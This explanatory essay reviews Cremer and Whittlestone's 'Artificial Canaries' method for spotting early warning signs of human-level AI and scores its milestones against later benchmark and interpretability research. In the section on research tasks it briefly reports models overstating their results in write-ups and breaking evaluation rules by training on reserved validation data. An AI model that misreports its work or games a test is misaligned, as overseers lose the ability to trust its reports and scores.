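# Cremer and Whittlestone's "Artificial Canaries" (2021): which of its milestones AI has reached, and how well the method anticipated them

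## What the paper proposed: 25 interviews, 34 milestones and three canaries

In AI forecasting, a canary is an early sign that a much larger advance may be coming. The word comes from the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had already applied it to AI when Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021) developed the idea into a method in *Artificial Canaries*. They proposed asking experts what AI cannot yet do, working out which of those abilities depend on which, and then watching for the few that would make many others possible. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Whittlestone at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both research centres concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Their main worked example produced 34 milestones and three candidate canaries, which can now be checked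 against nearly six years of AI progress.

### Why dates were not enough

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warning of transformative AI, meaning any of a range of advances that could affect society in large and hard-to-reverse ways. Regulators have long struggled with such technology because its effects are hard to foresee before anyone deploys it, and afterwards it may be too late to change them. The two hoped for a warning early enough that governments could still act and the public could still have a say through participatory technology assessments. These are organised exercises, such as citizen juries, in which non-experts help to judge a technology. A canary would give the participants something definite to discuss.

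Existing surveys were little help here. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had asked researchers when the probability of high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, also asked for HLMI dates, along with 32 questions about when AI would reach narrower milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone thought such questions were often ambiguous and the choice of experts too narrow, and they noted that respondents had no training in forecasting. Their main complaint, which would apply even to good forecasts, was that nobody can learn from a date alone why two experts disagree, what would change their minds, or what to watch in the meantime. Individual answers to the 2017 survey ranged from high confidence in HLMI within a decade to a 10% chance of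 it by the end of the century, and readers can't tell from the numbers who had the better reasons.

Projects that track AI progress, such as Stanford's AI Index, had the opposite weakness. They collected many indicators but did not systematically try to rank them by what they might lead to.

Papers have defined HLMI differently, which matters when marking the results. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues required a machine to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task. Cremer and Whittlestone stayed closer to the typical person, defining HLMI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that performs at the level of an average human adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. Their definition sets no condition on cost. Their 2020 workshop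 version of the work, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, used the same definition but added a footnote explaining it as the cognitive ability to do every task better than human workers, which is a far higher standard. The 2021 paper drops the footnote and keeps the average-adult standard.

### The three steps

Cremer and Whittlestone based their method on the claim that abilities come in sequence, so a few of them open the way to many more. They argued this from human evolution, where a musical protolanguage may have made grammar possible. Their other example was deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on data, where a few general techniques arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress on image recognition, translation and speech recognition. If future progress follows the same pattern, someone who knew which abilities depend on which others could tell which advances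 to worry about.

The method starts with choosing an event and a group of experts from several disciplines. The event here is HLMI, though Cremer and Whittlestone also sketched the method for election manipulation. To find milestones on the way to the event, the experts are asked about the limitations of current AI. Machine-learning researchers lack the expertise to say how to reach HLMI, but they know from their daily work where today's methods fall short, and psychologists can say which human capacities machines still lack. Each limitation is then converted into a milestone. If experts report that networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, for example, the milestone is a network that keeps learning without that loss. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested collecting the milestones through interviews, then surveying a much broader group to find out which ones are widely agreed on.

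Asking this way gets better-informed answers, but the result is a list of what current methods do badly, which isn't necessarily what HLMI requires. Some of the interviewees thought a machine might reach HLMI with some of those faults.

Next, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which the milestones are nodes connected by arrows. An arrow from A to B means, at minimum, that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. The experts can choose to give it a stronger meaning, such as that A causes B or that B is impossible without A. They can draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or debate a single graph and vote where they cannot agree. In the workshop version, Cremer and Whittlestone favoured a variant called a fuzzy cognitive map, in which each milestone has a value between 0 and 1 for how far it is present, and each arrow can have a weight. With the weights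 filled in, one could use the map to simulate how progress on one milestone affects the others.

The canaries are then chosen from the finished graph. A milestone qualifies if it has many outgoing arrows, because progress on it should lead to progress on many others. The 2021 paper added that a milestone can also qualify if it is a bottleneck, the only route to some later milestone of great importance. The experts and the conveners decide how many arrows count as "many".

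### The interviews

The milestones for the HLMI example came from interviews Cremer held with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. Eight worked in machine learning and seven in other areas of computer science, all of them on AI. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. (The workshop version classifies them slightly differently, with nine in machine learning and five in computer science.) The experts ranged from doctoral students to professors, and most lived around London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco Bay. Cremer says the sample leaned heavily towards white men.

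Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and followed a loose guide. Cremer asked, for instance, what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. Cremer alone conducted the interviews, took the notes and sorted the answers.

The interviewees all thought deep learning was useful, but they disagreed about how far it could go. The optimists expected existing methods to keep improving with more data and computing power, and thought new skills such as reasoning and planning might emerge along the way. Some found it plausible that all the foundational insights already existed and that trial and error could do the rest, even without a good theory of why the networks worked. The pessimists thought essential insights were missing. They often argued from what they knew of animal intelligence, and they doubted that more data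 would produce abstract representations or a real command of language. They saw scaling as infeasible or inefficient, since networks needed disproportionately more data for each new feature, and they thought the easy gains might soon run out. OpenAI acted on the optimists' view with GPT-3, a large language model that appeared between the last interviews and the 2021 paper.

Both camps contributed to the list of milestones. An optimist could name grammar as a current shortcoming that scale would remove, while a pessimist could name it as proof that an insight was missing. Cremer had chosen the interviewees for the variety of their arguments, not as a representative sample, and the list doesn't record why they named a limitation or how many of them agreed. A limitation that most of them stressed would therefore look the same as one that a single person raised.

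Cremer's paper on the interviews lists 40 limitations, while both versions of the canaries paper list 34 milestones without explaining the difference. At least one of the dropped limitations, the vulnerability of networks to adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool them), still has a node on the causal graph. Six of the 34 milestones, including interpretability and conscious perception, have no node there.

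The 34 milestones vary in scope and in how easily they can be tested. Grammar, the ability to build and take apart correct sentences, is narrow and easy to test, while common sense is broad and hard to test. The appendix defines interpretability as the ability of humans to interpret what goes on inside a network, so that milestone is not an ability of AI. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms and conceded that several milestones may be the same problem under different names. For example, representation is close to variable binding, and cross-domain generalisation is close to analogical reasoning. A count of how many of the 34 have been reached may therefore include some advances twice.

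### Flexible memory and the other two canaries

Flexible memory is the one canary that Cremer and Whittlestone worked through in full. It is the ability to store, recognise and retrieve knowledge in a form that the system can update and reuse in new tasks. On the map, one arrow runs into flexible memory and five run out, and Cremer and Whittlestone gave a reason for each arrow.

| Arrow | The authors' reason |
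|---|---|
| From abstract representations to flexible memory | Raw input has too many dimensions to store as it is, so memory needs compressed, and therefore abstract, representations. |
| From flexible memory to reinterpretation (re-sorting old data in the light of new, without retraining) | The system has to retrieve what it stored earlier and alter it. |
| From flexible memory to learning from dynamic data (a stream that keeps changing) | The learner has to store, find and modify earlier data as new data comes in. |
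| From flexible memory to continual learning (learning on as new data arrives) | The same reason: learning over time takes storage, correct retrieval and revision. |
| From flexible memory to brittle environments (complex settings with unclear or long-delayed rewards) | An agent has to remember past actions and rewards, and keep revising its best guess about what earns a reward. |
| From flexible memory to analogical reasoning (seeing abstract similarity across domains) | To compare representations of earlier observations, a system must first form, recognise and retrieve them. |

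These arguments rest on what each task seems to demand. None cites an experiment, and the authors offered them as first hypotheses for a wider group of experts to examine. They are plausible but vague about the kind of memory involved. A system that looks things up in a separate store of text fits the definition fairly well, but it is much less clear that such a store brings continual learning any closer.

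The arrows imply a rough order of events. Progress on memory should come first, and progress on the other five should then become more likely. A single exception would not disprove the map, because an arrow only means that one advance makes another more likely. But that part of the map would look wrong if continual learning stood still for years after memory had improved, or if analogical reasoning arrived while memory was still poor.

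The incoming arrow starts from another canary, representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement. Variable binding means attaching a symbol or role to a particular content, so that the same rule can be reused with different content. Someone who understands "x gave y to z", for example, can put in any giver, gift and receiver. Disentanglement means representing the components of an input separately, so that a system trained on blue cars and yellow bananas could recognise a blue banana. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that these representations underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. If they were right, this canary should give the earliest warning of the three, because flexible memory is itself a canary.

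The remaining canary is positing unobservables, which means recognising and using things that do not show in the visual features of a scene, such as number or intention. A camera can record a hand moving towards a cup, but not the wish to drink. Cremer and Whittlestone hypothesise that the ability to form and handle abstract concepts is an important prerequisite for positing unobservables, which in turn matters for reasoning about causes. The text spells out only these two links, which is few for a milestone whose importance as a canary depends on how much it unlocks.

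The three canaries cover five of the 34 milestones, because the node for representations combines three milestones. The text names nine more downstream of the canaries. It describes no arrows for the other 20, though most of them appear on the map.

The workshop version, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, won the best-paper award at a 2020 workshop on measuring AI progress. It proposed only two canaries, flexible memory and "symbol-like representations", an earlier name for the canary about variable binding. Positing unobservables was already a milestone but not yet a canary. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone also listed learning how to learn among the abilities that flexible memory would unlock, and in 2021 they replaced it with the updating of old interpretations. The interviews, the 34 milestones and the two people drawing the map were the same, yet within months the method had produced a different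 set of canaries. *Artificial Canaries* gives no reason for the change. The choice of canaries evidently depends a good deal on who draws the map and when.

### An illustration that nobody carried through

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that they had used little of their method. They drew the map alone and called it "far from definitive". They wrote that the earlier map was only one of many possible ones, and cited a survey in which experts had found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. No group of experts debated the arrows on the map, although Cremer and Whittlestone held that the value of the method lies in such deliberation. They also did not run the broader survey meant to confirm the milestones. In 2020 they described their findings as the basis for a full study with more experts, and in 2021 they left the testing to future work. When Cremer and Whittlestone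 (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, republished the text as a book chapter, it still used a map they had drawn alone.

The map also lacks most of what a forecaster would want in order to score it. It has no dates, so no milestone can be counted as late. Its arrows have no weights, so strong and weak dependencies look the same. The appendix defines each milestone as "the ability to" do something, without saying how well or how often. The authors held that people could learn how accurate the method is only by trying it and tracking its predictions as research goes on.

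Checking this map against later progress therefore mostly tests an illustration. The arrows were guesses by two well-informed people. If they turn out wrong, that may be the fault of those guesses, and a group of experts might have drawn better ones. If they turn out right, that is weak evidence about how a larger group would do. The milestones are a better test because they came from interviews, so whether AI has reached them is some evidence of how useful it is to ask experts what current methods cannot do.

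Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that a wrong map could waste resources and draw attention away from more important matters. They still preferred mapping to the realistic alternative, in which individual scholars make ad hoc guesses or nobody tries at all. They also preferred false alarms to misses, and suggested a low threshold for calling something a canary. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the method harder to fault, because a canary that warns of nothing then counts as an acceptable false alarm.

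The assumption about timing is more serious. A canary is useful as a warning only if some time passes before what follows, and Cremer and Whittlestone admitted that in some cases progress on the later milestones could come very quickly. Their map has no dates, so readers can't tell whether a canary gives five years' notice or five weeks'. They suggested that later work might add timescales to the graphs. They also saw a risk that the exercise would speed up the progress it was meant to warn of, since a good map of the milestones is also a research plan. They advised caution but judged the benefits larger than the risk, though they didn't try to measure either.

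The paper sets no thresholds for reaching its milestones, so anyone checking them has to choose a standard. The natural one is in the definition of HLMI. A milestone counts as reached if AI systems show the ability reliably, at the level of an average adult. It counts as partly reached if they show it only in some settings or match an average adult only some of the time, and as not reached if the best systems still fall clearly short. This standard is too low for some milestones. An average adult cannot design a neural network or search for a mathematical proof, so a machine can meet the standard on those without doing anything impressive. And some milestones cannot be judged at all, because no available test would settle whether AI has reached them. The clearest candidate is conscious perception, which the appendix defines as the ability to experience the world from a first-person perspective.

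## Test scores for the milestones outside the canaries' reach

The map hardly matters for 21 of the 34 milestones. The 2021 text ties 19 of them to no canary. The other two, grammar and mathematical reasoning, lie downstream of a canary but have their own test scores. By the average-adult standard, AI has reached six of the 21, partly reached twelve and not reached one. Nobody can yet judge the remaining two.

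| Milestone | Best evidence | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Readers could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones | 2020 | Reached |
| Reading comprehension | Models passed human baselines on short passages, then took in whole novels | 2021–2024 | Reached |
| Common sense | Models caught up with people on trick questions about everyday life | 2026 | Reached |
| Mathematical reasoning | A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | Reached |
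| Theorising and hypothesising | A model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts | 2026 | Reached |
| Architecture search (designing networks automatically) | A search program beat the best hand-designed image networks | 2017 | Reached |
| Visual question answering | Models pass standard tests but fail some that people find easy | 2026 | Partly reached |
| Meta-learning (learning how best to learn) | Models pick up tasks from examples in the prompt | 2020 | Partly reached |
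| Efficient learning (from little data) | Models solve puzzles from a few examples, after vast training | 2024 | Partly reached |
| Cross-domain generalisation | Models work in many fields, but below one employer's standard | 2026 | Partly reached |
| Context-sensitive decisions | The same workplace test | 2026 | Partly reached |
| Hierarchical decomposition | Models break up long projects but struggle to pick out parts of images | 2026 | Partly reached |
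| Active learning (self-directed) | Models choose experiments, on problems that people set | 2026 | Partly reached |
| Generating valuation functions (scoring outcomes under new rules) | GPT-4 wrote better scoring code than experts, after several rounds | 2023 | Partly reached |
| Learning from inaccessible data | A geometry program learned from machine-made examples | 2024 | Partly reached |
| Learning in simulation | A drone with mostly simulated training beat human champions | 2023 | Partly reached |
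| Uncertainty estimation | Models' judgements are more confident than people's | 2026 | Partly reached |
| Interpretability | Researchers can find and alter some concepts inside a model | 2024 | Partly reached |
| Scalability | Each gain takes disproportionately more computing power | 2020 | Not reached |
| Metric identification | Most tests hand the model its measure of success | – | Cannot be judged |
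| Conscious perception | No agreed test exists | – | Cannot be judged |

### Milestones that fell before publication

Some of the list was out of date when it appeared. Two years before Cremer's first interview, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, used a program to search for the building blocks of an image-recognition network. The resulting network was more accurate than the best one people had designed. The appendix specifies the "best" architecture for a task, but engineers can't guarantee that any more than a search can.

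By the benchmarks of the time, AI had also reached the reading comprehension milestone. In 2019 models passed the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, including some that can't be answered from the text. In January 2021, the month before *Artificial Canaries* came out, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a harder set of language tasks with a human baseline of 89.8. But those tests use short passages, and Cremer and Whittlestone define the milestone as understanding narratives, themes and relations between characters in long texts. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Models that could take in a whole novel arrived in 2023 and 2024, so AI reached the milestone as written later than the benchmarks suggest.

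GPT-3 came out a few months after the last interviews. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that people trying to tell its short news articles from human-written ones were right only 52% of the time, which leaves little doubt about its grammar. The paper also showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. With 32 examples of each task, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE. The paper presented this in-context learning as a kind of meta-learning, and it is certainly part of what the interviewees thought was missing. But the milestone is learning how best to learn in each domain. A model that picks up a task from its prompt hasn't chosen a way of learning, and its weights keep nothing of the task afterwards.

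When Cremer's paper on the interviews was discussed online in 2021, the essayist Gwern Branwen objected that the interviews predated GPT-3 and several other advances, and found some of the quotations "endearingly obsolete". Branwen also predicted that the pessimists, if asked again, would repeat themselves more loudly. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to let readers engage with the position they did not hold. Cremer thought a year of progress could not settle the dispute, because both camps relied partly on worldviews that nobody could yet test. This is a fair defence of the interviewees' arguments but a weaker defence of the list of milestones, since a milestone can only give warning before it is reached.

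In 2023 a reader returned to the discussion after an argument about whether machine-learning experts can readily name obstacles to human-level AI, and remarked that most of the barriers on Cremer's list had already been "smashed through". The reader's example was grammar, which is about the easiest item on the list. The remark was premature by the stricter standard used here, since AI has still fully reached only six of these 21 milestones. Another participant was more accurate, naming two remaining faults of deep learning, its need for large amounts of data and its weak generalisation beyond what it was trained on.

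### Mathematics, from 7% to the Riemann hypothesis

Cremer and Whittlestone define mathematical reasoning as the ability to develop, identify and search proofs and to follow logical deduction. Weeks after their paper appeared, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of 12,500 competition problems. The best model solved 6.9% of them. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that enlarging models alone would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning, much as the pessimists had told Cremer.

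Google's Minerva beat the student's score in June 2022 with 50.3%, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist's in September 2024 with 94.8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind then reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

Research mathematics followed within about a year. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not moved for at least a decade, for under $2,000 in tokens each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. A bigger release in October did include the number of problems attempted. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on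 372 of them, roughly 9%. Of the 372, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for 42%. It also withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than refute existing conjectures.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. According to djbinder, by early December AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. An average adult can do none of this and would probably have done worse than Minerva in 2022, so the paper's standard stopped being informative for mathematics about four years ago.

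### What a good score can hide

Visual question answering shows the risk of declaring a milestone reached too early. In 2022 Google's PaLI model scored 84.3% on the standard test, against a human baseline of 80.8%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six frontier models on ActiveVision, which has 85 questions of 17 kinds, such as counting the regions in a drawing or the loops in a tangle. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% correctly and failed every question in 11 of the 17 kinds. Three people averaged 96.1%. The human sample is tiny and newer models have come out since, but the gap is very large for a milestone that AI had supposedly reached in 2022.

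Models have done better on common sense. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. People score 95.6%. SimpleBench is a harder test, with over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on it, and Claude Fable reached 81.9%. SimpleBench's makers have since struck out their statement that people outperform every model. As the appendix describes it, the milestone requires only background beliefs that are useful across domains, and models plainly have those.

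*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer 544 prompts that most people should find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each family is based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on the models' weak spots. The top five of 18 models still got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

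Random errors compound, which explains some of that fall. A model that errs at random 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, so a drop of this size needn't mean that the model lacks an ability altogether. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This is why the table counts common sense as reached but not visual question answering.

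Consistency is not one of the 34 milestones. Cremer had asked what deep learning could not do, and it is hard to answer that question by describing a system that can do something but occasionally fails.

### Research and other long tasks

The evidence on theorising seems contradictory at first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt on each problem became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, meaning that it needed less than half the computing time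 to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it lies above the human baseline of 1.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models the less structured task of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. They had difficulty judging ideas in advance, too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two research proposals on AI safety. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher.

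These results are consistent once we account for who chose the problem and how soon the answer came back. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and chose tasks with quick feedback. Models are much less impressive without those aids. But the milestone is proposing testable hypotheses and understanding how data bear on them, and an average adult would do far worse than Opus 5.5 on any of these tests. AI has therefore reached the theorising milestone by the paper's standard, though it still trails good researchers at having new ideas.

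*TasteVal* also bears on active learning and hierarchical decomposition. A model had up to five days to explore a problem, which it had to break into a sequence of smaller experiments. It worked without supervision, but people had set the goal, and its weights did not change during the work. The definition of hierarchical decomposition covers objects as well as tasks. On the ActiveVision questions about counting connected components, no model got more than one in five right, while people got nearly all of them. Better measurements of long projects may be slow to come, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

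Ordinary office work gives the best evidence on context-sensitive decisions and cross-domain generalisation, because it mixes unwritten constraints with many kinds of task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch's employees are not average adults, so this doesn't prove that the models fall below the standard in "Artificial Canaries". "Partly reached" is therefore a cautious verdict for both milestones.

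### Learning from little data

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can learn from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unknown rule is applied, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computing power, while people average about 64% on a comparable public set. ARC's makers have since released harder versions.

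But o3 had an enormous amount of training before it attempted those puzzles. A child of 13 has heard fewer than 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Models can learn quickly from a prompt only because of this earlier training, which takes far more language than a child needs.

Scalability is the only one of the 21 milestones that AI has clearly not reached. It means learning to handle new features without disproportionately more data, parameters and computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05, so cutting the error by a tenth takes roughly eight times the computing power. Better algorithms have since achieved more with the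 same computing power, but returns still diminish. Scaling worked despite the inefficiency that pessimists correctly identified and expected to defeat it, because companies paid for the extra computing power.

Developers have also worked around missing data where a computer can generate the experience. Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*, trained AlphaGeometry on 100 million machine-made examples, and it solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone controller in simulation, and it won 15 of 25 races against human champions. They still needed data from real flights to correct the simulator. The appendix requires *all* relevant experience to come from simulation, which is possible in chess but rarely in the physical world.

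### Milestones without a good test

A valuation function scores how good an outcome is, and the milestone is to produce one immediately when the rules change. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such scoring code for 29 simulated robot tasks, and its code beat human experts' code on 83% of them. But GPT-4 needed several rounds of trial and error, so it did not produce the code "immediately". It also received a human-written measure of success for checking each attempt.

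That last detail is why nobody can judge metric identification, the ability to choose a measure that, when optimised, achieves what one wanted. *TasteVal* and Epoch's test supply the measure too. They can catch a model cheating on the measure it is given. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for this and found that the most common violation was training on data that the rules reserved for validation, though none of the newest models' official submissions broke the rules. Choosing a good measure is a different skill from not cheating on one, and people are often bad at it.

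Tests of how well models handle uncertainty give mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before the training that turned it into an assistant, but much less closely afterwards. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, describes the models' judgements as systematically over-confident and less graded than human ones. The models it compares most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the latest.

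The average-adult standard does not fit the interpretability milestone, which requires researchers to understand a network well enough to manipulate its workings. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found millions of patterns inside Claude 3 Sonnet that correspond to recognisable concepts. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They believed they had found only a small part of the concepts in the model.

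There is no such partial success for conscious perception. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived a checklist of indicators from several scientific theories and concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness. Someone who rejects those theories has no reason to accept the checklist. Whether AI has reached this milestone matters little here, because HLMI is defined by performance and a system could qualify without experiencing anything.

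### Compared with forecasts that had dates

The surveys that Cremer and Whittlestone criticised at least gave dates that can be checked. In the 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for AI writing a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. The median forecast for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker was about 2022, when no robot came close. A later survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their median forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years. AI solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in three years.

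The list of milestones has no dates, so it could not be wrong in that way, and it would look just as good if the proof had come in 2060. It can be wrong only in what it includes or leaves out. It includes scalability, which AI turned out not to need for most of this progress, and leaves out consistency, which the best models still lack.

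## The three canaries: experiments inside models, behavioural tests and memory in deployed systems

AI has partly reached all three canaries. Language models reliably connect names with attributes in text but often mix up the features of objects in images. They can look things up and keep notes, but they don't keep learning from their work as people do. They can usually work out what a character in a story believes, but they miscount the objects in a picture.

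The table covers the five milestones that make up the canaries, the seven other milestones that the canaries were supposed to make more likely, and object permanence.

| Milestone | Best evidence | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A model turns words into variables that are largely abstract | 2025 | Reached |
| Variable binding | Models tag each name and its attribute as a pair | 2023 | Reached |
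| Concept formation | Models work with the concepts of research mathematics | 2026 | Reached |
| Analogical reasoning | Models beat average people at puzzles about unfamiliar rules | 2024 | Reached |
| Causal reasoning | A model chose informative experiments and drew conclusions from them | 2026 | Reached |
| Disentanglement | Models separate colour from shape but recombine them wrongly | 2026 | Partly reached |
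| Flexible memory | Models search and keep notes but store little in their weights | 2025 | Partly reached |
| Positing unobservables | Models infer beliefs in stories but miscount objects in images | 2026 | Partly reached |
| Reinterpretation | Models often stick to an early mistake in a conversation | 2025 | Partly reached |
| Learning from dynamic data | Models do worse when instructions arrive bit by bit | 2025 | Partly reached |
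| Brittle environments | Models can work on research for days but fall short at office work | 2026 | Partly reached |
| Object permanence | Video models pass simple tests and fail harder ones | 2025 | Partly reached |
| Continual learning | New updates to a model's weights erode earlier ones | 2025 | Not reached |

### Binding in text

The best evidence on binding comes from experiments that alter a model's internal workings. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave short texts about where people live to a version of Meta's LLaMA model. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to link Bob to Thailand rather than France.

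Feng and Steinhardt suspected that the model does this with tags. As it reads, a language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. They proposed that a country's activation is a simple sum:

activation = content (France) + tag (first pair)

The activation for "Alice" would carry a matching tag. To answer a question about Alice, the model would look for the country whose tag matches hers.

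To test this, they ran the model on hundreds of such texts and subtracted the first country's average activation from the second's. Because the countries varied from text to text, their content cancelled out, leaving only the difference between the two tags. They then added this difference to the activation for France and subtracted it from the activation for Thailand, which swapped the tags without changing the countries. If they were right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

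The model's accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped both, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

They found these tags in every sufficiently large model they examined from two families, and the tags worked more reliably in larger models. But the texts contained only two or three pairs, and on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also criticised the narrow settings of some earlier tests of how models retrieve paired items.

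Later experiments showed models learning to bind without components designed for it. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small model on 17-line programs that set letters equal to numbers or to other letters. To find the value of one letter, the model had to follow a chain of up to four steps and ignore irrelevant lines. At first it guessed, with 12% accuracy. It then learned to favour numbers in the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Eventually it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy exceeded 99.9%.

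Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama3-70B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. They showed it arbitrary words arranged in patterns such as ABA or ABB, and it completed a new example correctly 95% of the time. Some components of the model converted the words into variables, others predicted the next variable, and a third group converted that variable back into a word. Disabling any of the three groups reduced the probability of the right answer to near zero. The variables kept some trace of the particular words, so they were not perfectly abstract. But people's reasoning also depends somewhat on its content, so this is no reason to deny that AI has reached the representation milestone.

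### Binding in images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have more trouble matching features to objects. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that one such model tags each object by its position. When they swapped the position tags of two objects, the model reported the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. They traced the model's mistakes about which features belong together to failures of this mechanism.

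In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) explained why such failures happen. Their model represented colour and shape separately, so a green L and a red T each partly matched a green T. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went to these partial matches.

The map puts disentanglement and variable binding in a single canary node, but progress on one can make the other harder. Representing colour and shape separately helps a model recognise its first blue banana, but also makes the model more likely to mistake which object in a picture is blue.

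People get around the problem by looking at one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues taught small open models to do something similar by writing down each object's coordinates before giving a total. They trained the models on pictures of up to ten objects and tested them on pictures of 11 to 15. Models trained to give the total directly fell to 0% accuracy on the larger numbers, while those that wrote down coordinates first still counted well. Stronger models benefit from similar help. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on searching three-dimensional scenes rose from 0.80 to 0.86 when visual structure was added to the images.

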